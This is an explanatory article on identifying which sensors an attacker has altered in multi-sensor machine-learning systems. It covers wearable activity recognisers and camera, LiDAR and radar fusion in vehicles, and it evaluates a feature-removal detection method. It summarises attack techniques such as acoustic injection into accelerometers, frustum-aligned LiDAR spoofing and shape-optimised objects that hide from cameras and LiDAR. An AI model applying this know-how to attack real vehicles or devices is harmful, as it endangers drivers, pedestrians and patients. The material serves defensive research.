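# Identifying the Sensors Behind an Adversarial Example, and Why Detection Is Hard

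## What is a sensor-level adversarial example, and what does identifying its sensors mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, and it can still work when the model receives the input through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that an image classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them.

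That experiment involved one camera and one picture. Many systems today use a fusion model, which combines several sensors or kinds of input into one output. A self-driving car may combine cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and a health monitor may combine several devices on one body. An attacker who reaches only part of such a system can attempt a sensor-level attack, which changes the readings of some sensors and leaves the others alone. The operator then wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the input and, if so, which sensors the false readings came from. Finding those sensors is called sensor identification.

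### An activity recogniser with three devices

Much of the work on identifying attacked sensors uses the same small wearable system, which serves as the running example here. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) trained a neural network to recognise a person's activity from devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. Each device has an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. The chest device also has an electrocardiogram sensor, which measures the heart's electrical signal, while the wrist and ankle devices each have a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and a magnetometer, which measures magnetic field. The data come from MHealth, an open dataset of ten people performing twelve activities, such as standing, cycling and climbing stairs, recorded at 50 readings a second. The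 network takes in 500 successive readings, or ten seconds of data, and outputs a probability for each activity.

With all three devices, the network could recognise every activity, but comparable models that Kurniawan and colleagues trained on single devices did worse. The chest model could not tell standing from sitting, the wrist model did badly on walking, and the ankle model, the best of the three, still missed 12% of the standing data. So the devices overlap a good deal in the information they supply, but each also supplies something that the others lack. Because of this overlap, or redundancy, data from the uncompromised devices can contradict false data from a compromised one. An attacker who controls one device has the most freedom to falsify the information that only that device supplies.

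### The threat model in symbols

Let x be the list of all sensor readings at one moment, m numbers in total. The ankle device contributes nine of them, three axes from each of its three sensors. Let B be a list of the same length made of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the attacker controls the reading. The symbol ∘ means multiplication position by position, so B∘x keeps the readings under the attacker's control and blanks out the rest. Finally, G is the attack generator, a function that takes what the attacker can see and returns a perturbation, the amounts to add. The altered readings are

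x′ = x + B∘G(B∘x)

Suppose there are four readings, x = (2, 5, 1, 7), and the attacker controls the last two, so B = (0, 0, 1, 1). The attacker sees (0, 0, 1, 7). If G returns (3, 1, 0.5, −2), the outer B sets the first two amounts to zero, and the model receives x′ = (2, 5, 1.5, 5).

B appears twice because it limits both what the attacker sees (inside the brackets) and what the attacker changes (outside them). In the full version, G uses all visible readings up to the present, since an activity such as walking can be recognized only from readings over time. The attacker trains G in advance so that the fusion model assigns the altered readings to a chosen class, for instance classifying ten seconds of sitting as cycling.

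Unlike the usual description of adversarial examples, the formula puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as similar to the original input by some measure of distance. In a typical image attack, the attacker may therefore change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas a sensor-level attacker may change only a few values, perhaps by a lot. Kurakin and colleagues drew the same contrast between their own printouts and an attack on face recognition in which the attackers could heavily alter the pixels of a pair of spectacle frames but no others.

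On the other side, the operator receives x′ and never sees x or B. Identifying the attacked sensors means working out B from x′.

### Risk groups

Without further assumptions, the search has 255 candidates, because the three wearable devices hold eight sensors and any non-empty subset of them could have been attacked. Most of these candidates are implausible. For example, an intruder who has taken over the ankle device controls both its gyroscope and its accelerometer, so there is little reason to consider the two separately.

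In *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) therefore assume that the operator does not know which sensors an attacker controls but does know which ones would be compromised together. R is the set of risks, and each risk group S_r is the set of sensors that share risk r. Sensors connected to the same computer form one group, and sensors of the same type may form another because they may have the same flaw. In *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata add sensors in the same location and devices running the same operating system. Groups can overlap. For example, the ankle accelerometer is in one group with the other ankle sensors and in another with the other two accelerometers. If the operator worries only about whole devices being compromised, the number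 of candidates falls from 255 to three.

The saving depends on the list of groups being right. If an attacker controls the wrist magnetometer through one flaw and the ankle gyroscope through an unrelated one, no single group on a list of devices matches the attacked sensors. Sensors are also identified in whole groups, so an unattacked sensor that shares a device with an attacked one is flagged too.

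Other researchers make a similar simplification without using the name. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers attacks on either the camera or the radar and excludes simultaneous attacks on both. In the notation above, B can then take only two values. This restriction makes it possible to trace how a disturbance in each modality (kind of input) travels through the fusion model, but a real attacker might attack both sensors at once.

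### How an attacker reaches a sensor

The most direct way is to compromise the device. Earlier researchers altered wearable sensors' data by tampering with their software, and showed that someone with physical access can do the same by modifying the hardware. This route fits the threat model best, because an attacker who has compromised the ankle device can read and overwrite everything it sends.

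An attacker can also leave the device intact and inject a physical signal, because sensors respond to more than their designers intended. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such weaknesses, sorts these unintended responses by their physics. Some signals are of the right kind but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound picked up by a microphone. Others are of the wrong kind, such as a flickering laser beam that a microphone registers as sound. Researchers have attacked microphones from about 20 metres with ultrasound and from up to 25 metres with lasers. Attacks with radiated electromagnetic signals generally need to be much closer, and much of the equipment is expensive and bulky.

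For the wearable example, the relevant signal is sound. The accelerometers in phones and fitness bands contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right frequency makes the mass resonate. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues modelled the measured acceleration as the true acceleration plus a term for the sound, the same additive form as x′ above. They tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and could induce false fluctuating readings in 75% of them and false constant readings in 65%. With a $5 speaker, they added fake steps to a Fitbit at a rate of 3,000 an hour. Their attacker could neither touch the sensor nor see its digital readings, so the formula gives this attacker too much access. The mask inside the brackets should select fewer sensors than the one outside, because the attacker changes values without seeing them.

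Attackers can also target the sensors on vehicles. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes forged satellite signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position or time, and carefully timed laser pulses that imitate LiDAR returns. The pulses can make a nonexistent vehicle appear in the LiDAR data or hide a real obstacle.

The remaining route is to leave the sensor alone and place an object in the scene, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, which the camera records accurately. Xiao and colleagues exclude these attacks from their survey because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. Under the definition used here, the camera still counts as attacked because the attacker has changed its readings, so a camera can be attacked without anything being wrong with it. One object can also affect several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI*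 (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a LiDAR together. A designer who thought only about hardware would probably have put those two sensors in separate risk groups.

The attack route effectively determines which sensors are affected together. Breaking into a device gives the attacker access to everything on it. A tone tuned to one model of accelerometer can affect any unit of that model close enough to pick it up, and an adversarial object can affect any sensor that has it in view. Some attacks combine routes. *SenTrojan* (2026) investigates malicious circuits hidden inside a sensor, which make a previously resistant sensor respond to a crafted physical trigger. The attacker compromises the device first and injects the signal later.

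### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access to sensors is separate from their knowledge of the model. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Black-box attacks are feasible partly because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model often fools another. Kurakin and colleagues used this to fool an image-recognition app on a phone with printed pictures, without access to the app's model.

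The attacker in the wearable experiments knows the fusion model well but cannot observe two of the three devices. It is plausible that an attacker would know the model, since the operator may have used an openly available one, and an attacker who can query a closed model may be able to reconstruct it from its outputs. The term "white-box" can mislead. Xiao and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker knows details of the sensor, such as its resonant frequency, and they imply nothing about the downstream model. Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, conclude that "white-box" and "black-box" are insufficient by themselves. They want researchers to state what the attacker can learn, query and manipulate, and what counts as success.

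An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category, but they deserve separate treatment because an attacker can know every weight of the activity recogniser and not know that a detector monitors its inputs. Catching that attacker is much easier than catching one who knows the detector's rules and thresholds. Attackers can also have different aims. Most want a wrong output that nobody notices, but Xu and Li also list attacks on the response, which succeed when the system isolates something it should have kept. Against a method that identifies sensors, that would mean getting an uncompromised sensor flagged as compromised.

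### Detection, identification and recovery

The notation distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse. Detection is determining whether B contains any 1s. Sensor identification is finding where the 1s are. Recovery is finding the output that the fusion model would have given on the true readings x.

Identifying the altered sensors also detects the attack. In the method of Kurniawan and colleagues, an empty list of suspicious sensors means that the input is clean, and any entry means that it is flagged as adversarial. Detecting an attack, however, doesn't identify the sensors behind it. By their account, the earlier detectors they reviewed didn't go beyond detection because their purpose was to block bad inputs. Blocking is a sensible response when a stranger uploads one doctored picture, but it helps much less when an attacker controls the ankle device in a wearable system, because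 the next ten seconds of data will come from the same device.

Once an attacked sensor is identified, the operator can check it and replace it if necessary. In the meantime, the system can ignore its readings and use the other sensors, provided the model can handle missing inputs, as a feature-removable model is designed to do. After a break-in, the operator would examine the device's software and circuits, while after a sound attack they would look for a speaker. If the cause is a sticker on a road sign, replacing the camera won't help, but knowing which camera was affected tells the technician which field of view to search. Kurniawan and colleagues point out that if the system needs the attacked sensors to tell two states apart, ignoring them removes the attack but also the information needed to distinguish those states.

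### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose the activity recogniser processes 210 stretches of data, 200 of them untouched and ten in which an attacker has altered one device.

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs on which the method raises an alarm. If it raises one on 8 of the 200 clean stretches, the rate is 4%.

The other two measures, recall and precision, are about which devices the method flags. Suppose the method flags the altered device in nine of the ten attacked stretches, and in three of the ten it also flags a device the attacker didn't alter. Recall is the share of altered devices that the method flags, which is 9 out of 10, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged devices that the attacker altered, which is 9 out of 12, or 0.75.

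Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A method that flags all three devices every time has perfect recall and a precision of one third. The scores also depend on whether we count devices or sensors. If the attacker controls the ankle device and the method flags both ankle and chest, precision is 1/2 by device but 3/5 by sensor, because the ankle has three sensors and the chest two.

Kurniawan and colleagues rank recall above precision because they consider it important to catch the attacked sensors, even if some unattacked ones are flagged too. This is reasonable when a person inspects each flagged device. It is harder to accept when the system automatically discards data from flagged devices, because each false flag then removes good data, and a system with three devices has little to spare.

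### Two neighbouring problems

Forensic analysts use similar words for a different task. In source-camera identification, they try to determine which device took a picture by matching traces in the image, such as the faint noise pattern of a particular sensor chip, to a known camera. The picture may be entirely genuine. In the wearable system, the operator already knows which device each reading came from, or supposedly came from, and must decide which readings to trust.

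Identifying attacked sensors is closer to ordinary fault diagnosis, in which engineers have long looked for the sensor that is broken, drifting or badly calibrated. Readings from a faulty sensor can be statistically similar to those from an attacked one. Xu and Li separate the two cases by intent and by whether someone has optimised the input to make the model fail, and they warn that a high suspicion score does not usually settle the cause. The distinction still matters for detection because an attacker chooses errors that mislead the model, while a fault produces errors without regard to it. Kurakin and colleagues note that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger, so the size of a deviation is a poorer guide to an attack than to a fault. An attacker who learns of a new test can also redesign the attack to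 pass it, whereas a fault does not change in response.

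## How much can an attacker do through only some of the sensors?

An attacker who controls one device out of three has to change the model's answer while the other two keep sending true readings. Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether this is possible on the wearable activity recogniser, giving their attacker the ankle device. They trained the recogniser on eight of the ten people in the MHealth data and kept the last two as victims. To check that the recogniser did not rely on the ankle device alone, they used integrated gradients, an attribution method that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. It adds up how strongly the output responds to each input as the whole input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual values. For every activity, more than one device contributed to the output. Recognising standing, for example, depended on magnetometer readings from the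 ankle and wrist and on the wrist accelerometer.

### Guessing the readings the attacker cannot see

The best false reading for the ankle depends on what the chest and wrist are sending, which the attacker cannot see, so the attacker prepares by guessing. Kurniawan and colleagues built an estimator, a neural network that takes ankle readings and returns a guess x̂ of every reading on the body. They trained it on other people's data, against a second network that tried to tell its guesses from real recordings. The attacker then records the victim's ankle data, fills in the rest with the estimator, and trains the attack generator G on the result so as to make this quantity small:

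ℓ(f(x̂ + B∘G(B∘x̂)), C)

Here f is the activity recogniser, C is the activity the attacker wants f to output, and ℓ is a loss that falls as f gives C a higher probability. The attacker needs the guesses only to train G, because G uses the ankle readings alone during the attack.

Kurniawan and colleagues measured success as the share of time slots in which the recogniser output the attacker's chosen activity. They first tested an attacker with full knowledge, meaning that G had trained on the victims' real readings from all three devices. During the attack, G still received only ankle data. Every attempt to turn arm-raising into knee-bending worked. Turning jogging into running worked much less often, but the attack succeeded more than half the time even for the worst pair of activities.

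Attacks succeeded less often with guesses from an estimator trained on five people than with the real readings, and less often still when the estimator was trained on three. Training on three people instead of five raised the estimator's mean squared error only from 21.8 to 25.4 on walking, but from 20.0 to 35.6 on running.

Poor guesses made only some attacks fail. Starting from arm-raising and using the three-person estimator, the attacker usually produced "walking" but mostly failed to produce "jogging" or "jumping". The starting activity and the estimator were the same in all three cases, so the quality of the guesses cannot fully explain the difference. Integrated gradients explain the rest by showing that most of the evidence for walking came from the false ankle readings, which the attacker knows exactly.

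In other cases, much of the evidence for the wrong activity came from sensors whose readings the attacker had left alone. How the recogniser uses one input depends on the others, so a change at the ankle can alter which activity a true wrist reading supports. This kind of attack works only if the attacker has a good idea of what the wrist sensor is sending. It also makes the attacked device harder to find by checking which inputs contributed most.

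The altered data looked little like genuine recordings of the target activity, because the loss does not reward resemblance. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a defence might look for inconsistencies between the attacked device and the others. They add that an attacker could train the generator to keep its output close to normal data, though they did not try this.

Their results come from one model, two victims and one attacked device. An attacker who controls the chest device, which is less informative than the ankle device, might well achieve less. Kurniawan and colleagues examine which sensors matter most in a later paper, *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, which starts from the difficulty of protecting every device.

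### A blurred camera and a false radar

Sensors on a car differ more from one another than three motion sensors on a body do, and a fusion model may depend much more on one than on another. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues measured this for five openly available models, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth, the distance to each point in the scene. The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real drives. They altered the front camera's images in eight ways, with seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion. In separate tests, they altered the radar data in three ways, with wrong distances, extra "ghost" points and missing points.

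The table compares a strong camera attack with a strong radar attack. It gives the change in mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, for detectors and the change in average error for depth models.

| Model | Task | Strongest vertical blur on the camera | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | accuracy −25% | accuracy −4% |
| CRN | Detection | accuracy −25% | accuracy −8% |
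| RC-PDA | Depth | error +116% to +175% | error +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth | error +412% | error +13% |
| DORN | Depth | error +333% | error +17% |

Even the mildest vertical blur in the camera attack reduced RADIANT's accuracy by 20% and raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251%. Deleting 70% of the radar points reduced the two detectors' accuracy by less than 3%, and adding 10% ghost points very slightly improved both detectors.

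Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors pass through the models. Each model extracts separate features from the image and the radar points, then merges them. Because the image is dense and the radar points are sparse, the merged features depend more on the camera. Detectors of this type also tend to propose objects from the image first, keep only the radar points that match a proposal, and give doubtful points little weight. They therefore discard a ghost point on an empty stretch of road, but they have no comparable filter for false proposals from the camera. Depth models use the radar's distances more directly, so radar errors hurt them more.

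However, these attacks are crude because the blur and random radar errors are not fitted to the target model, so the small radar effects are weak evidence that radar is safe. An attacker might get ghost points past the filter by placing them where the camera already proposes an object.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues placed a simulated object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes and optimised its shape and texture so that a camera-LiDAR detector would miss the car underneath. Both sensors always registered the object, but they could optimise it against either sensor's branch of the model, or both. On the larger of their two datasets, an object optimised against the LiDAR branch hid 9.5% of the cars that the detector had previously found, not much more than the 5.1% for an object of random shape. An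 object optimised against the camera branch hid 42.8%, and one optimised against both hid 43.2%.

For comparison, an adversarial object made a LiDAR-only detector miss 23.8% of cars. Adding the camera made the system harder to fool through the LiDAR but easier to fool overall. On KITTI, the smaller dataset, the two detectors missed similar shares of cars, 32.8% with the camera and 31.9% without. Attacking one input can also severely degrade the performance of models that fuse three modalities.

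The rooftop object sometimes made the detector report nonexistent cars far away. A pixel indicates direction but not distance, so when the model projects image features into three dimensions, corrupted features can land on LiDAR points well behind the object. A false detection may therefore be far from the object that caused it.

### The range of attacks on vehicles

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, sorted 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 into 20 methods of attacking vehicle perception. The attackers used patterns on surfaces, physical objects or spoofed signals, and the effects depended on the sensor:

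- **Camera:** models misread traffic signs, lost lane markings, misjudged depth or tracked an object in the wrong place.
- **LiDAR:** besides phantom and vanishing obstacles, a flood of data slowed the processing.
- **Radar:** phantom vehicles appeared, real ones disappeared, or a vehicle seemed to move at the wrong speed.

A driver would not see some of these attacks. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared projections that are invisible to people but make a camera-based detector report objects that are not there.

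Only seven of the 48 studies attack fusion, and several of those seven interfere with a single sensor. Fifteen of the 48 include real-world tests. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy, but Khan and colleagues found that they seldom check whether fusion would stop that attack.

An attacker who spoofs only the LiDAR can fool a system that also uses a camera. If the false points appear where the camera shows empty road, a consistency check can filter them out. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this contradiction. When a system detects a car in a camera image, it draws a box around the car. That box corresponds to a frustum, a volume of space that widens with distance from the camera. A single image does not determine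 how far along the frustum the car is, so false LiDAR points anywhere inside it agree with the camera, even if they put a car at the wrong distance. All eight algorithms tested were vulnerable, including those that fuse camera and LiDAR data, and none of the existing defences against LiDAR spoofing stopped the attack. The attacker does not need to know the model.

Khan and colleagues simulated a more ambitious version, in which the attacker falsifies both sensors so that they agree. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. The evidence is thin because they show one representative scene and inserted the false data digitally instead of producing it with lasers. It is also unclear how much the false image contributed, because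 they call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model here but elsewhere in the same paper list it among detectors that use only LiDAR points.

### One object that misleads several sensors

Spoofing two sensors with separate signals is difficult because the signals have to match in place and time. A single physical object in view of all the sensors avoids this problem. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues used such objects to attack the assumption behind fusion as a defence, that at least one sensor is still giving correct results at any moment. They changed the objects' shapes because shape affects both the camera image and the laser returns, whereas a sticker hardly affects LiDAR, which responds mainly to shape. They optimised the shapes of ordinary roadside objects, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn or broken, until the fusion software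 of two open-source driving systems failed to detect them.

The objects succeeded in more than 91% of cases across three object types and 100 recorded driving scenes for each. A 3D-printed version avoided detection by a real LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up it avoided detection by both LiDAR and camera at 85–90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker fully knew the fusion algorithm, though objects made for one algorithm also worked against another about 75% of the time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) requires less knowledge because it optimises objects using only the detectors' confidence scores.

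*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) re-created the 2021 method for two newer camera-LiDAR detectors. The re-created method hid a traffic cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of placements but from BEVFusion in only 3%. The 3% may be partly due to the re-creation, since the older method was not designed for these detectors and had to be adapted. Cui and colleagues' own method alters the cone's colouring as well as its shape, and accounts for the earlier LiDAR sweeps that these detectors use. It hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 100% of placements and from BEVFusion in 81%. All their tests were digital, with no printed cone.

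They also measured how much each sensor contributed by giving the detector the altered cone through one sensor and the normal cone through the other. No real object could produce this combination, but it separates the effects of the two sensors. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a cone was present. Cui and colleagues counted a cone as hidden when confidence fell below 0.3.

| Sensor data showing the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
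|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Attacks on DeepInteraction succeed mainly through its camera, and attacks on BEVFusion mainly through its LiDAR. The weakest sensor therefore depends on the model and is not always the camera, despite the results of Tu and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues. An operator would have to test the model in use to find its weakest sensor.

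### What is left to compare against

The wearable attack leaves two devices uncompromised, and the attacker has to design it using guesses of their readings. This is probably the most favourable case for identifying the attacked sensor, although better guesses leave fewer inconsistencies to find.

Blurring the camera leaves the radar unaffected, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two sensors does not show which of them is wrong. Settling that depends on how many unattacked sensors there are. They also suggest predicting the present scene from earlier ones and suspecting the sensor whose reading differs more from the prediction, but they have not built or tested this.

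The frustum attack does not tamper with the camera, but the camera is of little use against it because the false points are at the wrong distance, which a single image measures poorly. An uncompromised sensor is not enough if it does not measure the quantity that the attacker falsified. Radar measures distance and might expose the false points.

An adversarial object can interfere with both camera and LiDAR. Radar may not help either, since Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Zhu and colleagues whose objects interfered with all three sensors. Comparing the current frame with earlier ones is also less useful here, because the object may have been in view for some time. Cui and colleagues tested this on a third detector, which uses only cameras and keeps a memory of earlier frames. Average confidence was 0.24 when the altered cone was in the current frame and a normal one was in the earlier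 frames, and it fell to 0.10 when the altered cone was in the earlier frames too. A check that predicts the current frame from those earlier frames would largely be comparing the altered cone with itself.

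## Can leaving sensors out one group at a time reveal the attacked ones?

An attacker who controls only the ankle device leaves the chest and wrist readings unaltered. To look for the attacked device, the operator can run the activity recogniser again without the ankle readings. If it outputs "cycling" with all three devices and "sitting" without the ankle, the evidence for cycling came from the ankle, and the operator should check that device first. The operator can test the other two devices the same way, leaving out only the wrist and then only the chest.

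An ordinary neural network is poorly suited to this because it was never trained on inputs with a device missing, so its output on such inputs means little. The Osaka University researchers who developed the idea first had to build a model that still works when some of its inputs are missing.

### A first version on handwritten digits

Tsunoda (2021), in *On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features*, tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, after finding no suitable open data from multiple sensors. Tsunoda divided each image into a grid of nine blocks and treated each block as a sensor, so the attacker could see and rewrite only one block. Of the 810 possible attacks (ten digits, nine wrong answers for each, nine blocks), Tsunoda tested the defence on 24 that worked more than 70% of the time.

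The defence has three steps:

1. An attribution method called SmoothGrad measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, averaged over several noisy copies of the picture. Blocks with a high total become suspects.
2. A second network, the feature-removed model, classifies the picture without the suspect block. It can name several digits if the rest of the picture fits several.
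3. If the second network gives a low probability to the classifier's original answer, the method reports an attack. If the original answer survives every removal but other digits also score highly each time, the method reports the picture as "suspicious".

| Pictures | Attack | Suspicious | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 attacked | 212 | 26 | 2 |
| 100 clean | 1 | 40 | 59 |

If only the "attack" label counts as an alarm, the method detects 88% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean pictures. If "suspicious" counts too, it detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 41% of clean pictures. Tsunoda says so many clean pictures are labelled suspicious because some blocks are needed to recognise a particular digit. For example, a 7 may be hard to tell from a 1 without the top middle block. Attacks on that block were also the hardest to confirm, with 7 of 20 labelled only suspicious.

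The second network's list of candidates included the true digit for 230 of the 240 attacked pictures, and the true digit was the only candidate for 132 of them. Tsunoda did not report how often the suspect block was the one the attacker had changed, so these results measure detection and recovery but not identification.

The first step is also risky because an attribution method could rule out the attacked group before the comparison begins. This could happen when much of the evidence for the wrong activity comes from unattacked sensors, as it sometimes did in the wearable attacks.

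### The feature-removable model

Kurniawan and colleagues adapted the method to the wearable system in a 2023 preprint and published a journal version in December 2024. They dropped the attribution step and tested every risk group. They also replaced the comparison of two different networks, which can disagree for reasons unrelated to any attack, with a single feature-removable model (FRM). The FRM does both the ordinary recognition with all sensors and the repeat runs with some left out.

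An FRM is a version of the activity recogniser with different first and last layers and a different training method. Its first layer replaces every omitted reading with zero. Each node in that layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, so a zero contributes nothing to the sum.

With fewer contributions, however, the sums would be smaller than those the later layers normally receive. The FRM corrects for this by multiplying them by N_all/N_selected, the total number of inputs divided by the number still in use. Kurniawan and colleagues took this scaling from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. For the wearable data, *MHEALTH* (Banos, Garcia and Saez, 2014) lists 23 channels, each a single stream of numbers such as one axis of a gyroscope. The ankle and wrist devices supply nine each, and the chest device supplies five, two of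 them from the electrocardiogram. The FRM therefore multiplies the sums by 23/14, or about 1.64, when the ankle device is left out, and by 23/18, or about 1.28, when the chest device is left out.

The FRM has to classify activities with some sensor data missing, so its last layer uses a sigmoid function, which scores each activity separately between 0 and 1. Classifiers usually end in a softmax function, which makes the outputs add up to 1. If standing and sitting look the same without the wrist device, softmax can give each no more than 0.5, so leaving out that device would seem to halve the support for the true activity. With a sigmoid, both can score 0.95.

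Training encourages the model to use this freedom. Kurniawan and colleagues left out randomly chosen inputs and minimised the loss

L = −Σ w(tᵢ) [tᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the score for activity i, and tᵢ is 1 for the true activity and 0 for the others. They set the weight w to 20 for the true activity and 1 for each of the others. Giving the true activity a score of 0.1 costs 20 × 2.3 = 46, while giving a false one a score of 0.9 costs only 2.3. So when in doubt, the model does better to include an activity than to leave it out.

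To see how strong this pull is, suppose an activity has probability p of being the true one, given the remaining readings. The score that minimises the expected loss is then 20p / (20p + 1 − p), which is 0.95 for p = 0.5 and still 0.69 for p = 0.1. The scores therefore can't be read as ordinary probabilities, and a low score means that the remaining sensors almost rule the activity out.

The identification method assumes that leaving out each device's sensors in turn can reveal the attacked ones. A true activity should keep a high score whichever device is missing, because training heavily penalizes the model for dropping a true activity. A false activity that depends on one device's readings should lose its score when that device is left out. Kurniawan and colleagues consider this signal unavoidable, since an attack that does not change the output achieves nothing.

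The changes barely affected activity recognition when all sensors were present. The FRM averaged 0.98 precision and 0.99 recall, compared with 0.98 for both in the original recogniser.

### From scores to suspects

The algorithm needs two thresholds. The first, α, determines which activities count as the model's answer, and the second, β, determines how much their scores must change to be suspicious.

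1. Run the FRM with all sensors and list every activity that scores above α.
2. Leave out one risk group, run the FRM again, and read off the scores of the listed activities.
3. If the difference exceeds β, mark every sensor in that group as suspicious.
4. Put the group back and repeat with the next one.

With three devices, the algorithm runs the model four times. If no activity passes α in the first step, the algorithm has nothing to compare and treats the input as clean. It would therefore miss an attack that only keeps every activity from passing α.

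Here is an example with invented scores, using α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The person is sitting, and the attacker uses the ankle device to make the recogniser output "cycling".

| Devices used | Score for sitting | Score for cycling | Drop in cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.08 | 0.97 | |
| Without chest | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Without wrist | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Without ankle | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

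Cycling is the only activity that scores above α in the first run, so the algorithm tracks only that score. The score falls by more than 0.1 only when the three ankle sensors are left out, so the algorithm marks those sensors. The last row also suggests what the person was really doing.

Now suppose the score for cycling without the wrist is 0.71 instead of 0.92. The drop is 0.26, so the algorithm also marks the wrist, although its readings are true. This can happen because false ankle readings can change which activity the true wrist readings seem to support. The algorithm treats drops of 0.26 and 0.94 the same way. Marking only the device with the largest drop would give the right answer here, but it would always miss part of an attack on two devices.

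Attacks on two devices are a problem for the published rule too. If the attacker controls both the ankle and wrist devices, and the false readings from either are enough to suggest cycling, the score stays high when only one is left out. The algorithm finds nothing unless the operator has listed the pair as a single risk group. Testing that group would leave only the chest device, which could not by itself tell standing from sitting.

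The choice of β also matters. If β is 0.1 and an activity scores close to 1 with all sensors, a device becomes suspicious when leaving it out drops the score below about 0.9. By the formula above, an ideally trained FRM gives a score of 0.9 when the activity has a probability of about 31% given the remaining sensors. So the algorithm marks a device as suspicious even if the others make the activity unlikely without contradicting it.

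### The experiment on the wearable system

Kurniawan and colleagues split the people as in their earlier attacks, with eight for training and two as victims, but this time the attacker could control any one of the three devices. Each device formed one risk group.

The results come from two people. For most activities, the data include 3,072 ten-second windows of 500 readings per person. But the recordings of most of those activities last one minute, enough for only six separate windows, so the windows must overlap almost completely and contain far less independent data than 3,072 separate windows would.

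The attacker knew the FRM and trained the attack generator on data from the same eight people. The only training goal was to make the FRM output the chosen activity when it used all the sensors. The attacker did not try to control the FRM's outputs when a device was left out, so the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

Attacks through the ankle succeeded most often, about 83% of the time when averaged over all pairs of true and chosen activities, compared with 53% through the wrist and 43% through the chest. Kurniawan and colleagues then tested the defence only on the successful attacks.

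To measure detection, they varied the threshold α with β fixed at 0.1, and the threshold β with α fixed at 0.7. Higher thresholds caused fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The best settings missed fewer than 3% of attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. An operator has to choose the thresholds before seeing any attacks, so might do somewhat worse. Even at 6%, a system that checks a new window every few seconds would raise false alarms often.

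For identification, they report an average recall of 0.92 and an average precision of 0.72. Kurniawan's doctoral thesis, *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning* (2024), gives the same figures.

### Does a recall of 0.92 fit the detailed results?

Kurniawan and colleagues also list recall for each combination of attacked device, true activity and chosen activity. Recall is 1.00 in 257 of the 265 combinations that have a value, and the unweighted average is 0.997.

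The average of 0.92 could still be right if some combinations contained many more attacks than others, but the imbalance would have to be extreme. The lowest recall in the list is 0.79, and if every other combination had perfect recall, that one would have to account for 38% of all attacks to bring the average down to 0.92.

More likely, the average and the list come from different runs or different sets of attacks. Other results do not match either. According to the table of attack success, no ankle attack turned jogging into walking, yet the recall table gives 1.00 for identifying the sensors behind such attacks. For ankle attacks that turn jumping into standing, the success rate is 1.00, but the recall table has no value.

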